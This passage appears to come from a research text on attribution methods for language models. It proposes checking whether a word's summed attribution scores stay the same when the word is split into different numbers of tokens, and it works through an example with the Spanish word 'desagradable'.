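A direct test would split the same words in different ways for the same model, add up the scores within each word and check whether the totals agree. Published studies of this kind appear to be rare. Truong and colleagues and Altinok ran similar tests, but the former compared different words and the latter compared different models. Neither they nor Zhao and Aletras examined attributions in byte-level models, where even a short word consists of several units.

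Such a test would work best with a model trained on several segmentations, so that none of the versions is unfamiliar. Suppose "desagradable" is a single token with a score of 0.6 in one version and three tokens with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the other. If the model gives the same output for both, splitting has divided the score without changing the word's total. If the totals differ, researchers would need to remove the whole word from each version and measure how much the output changes. Similar changes would suggest that the attribution method caused the difference in totals, rather than a difference in how the model used the word, and dissimilar changes would suggest the reverse.
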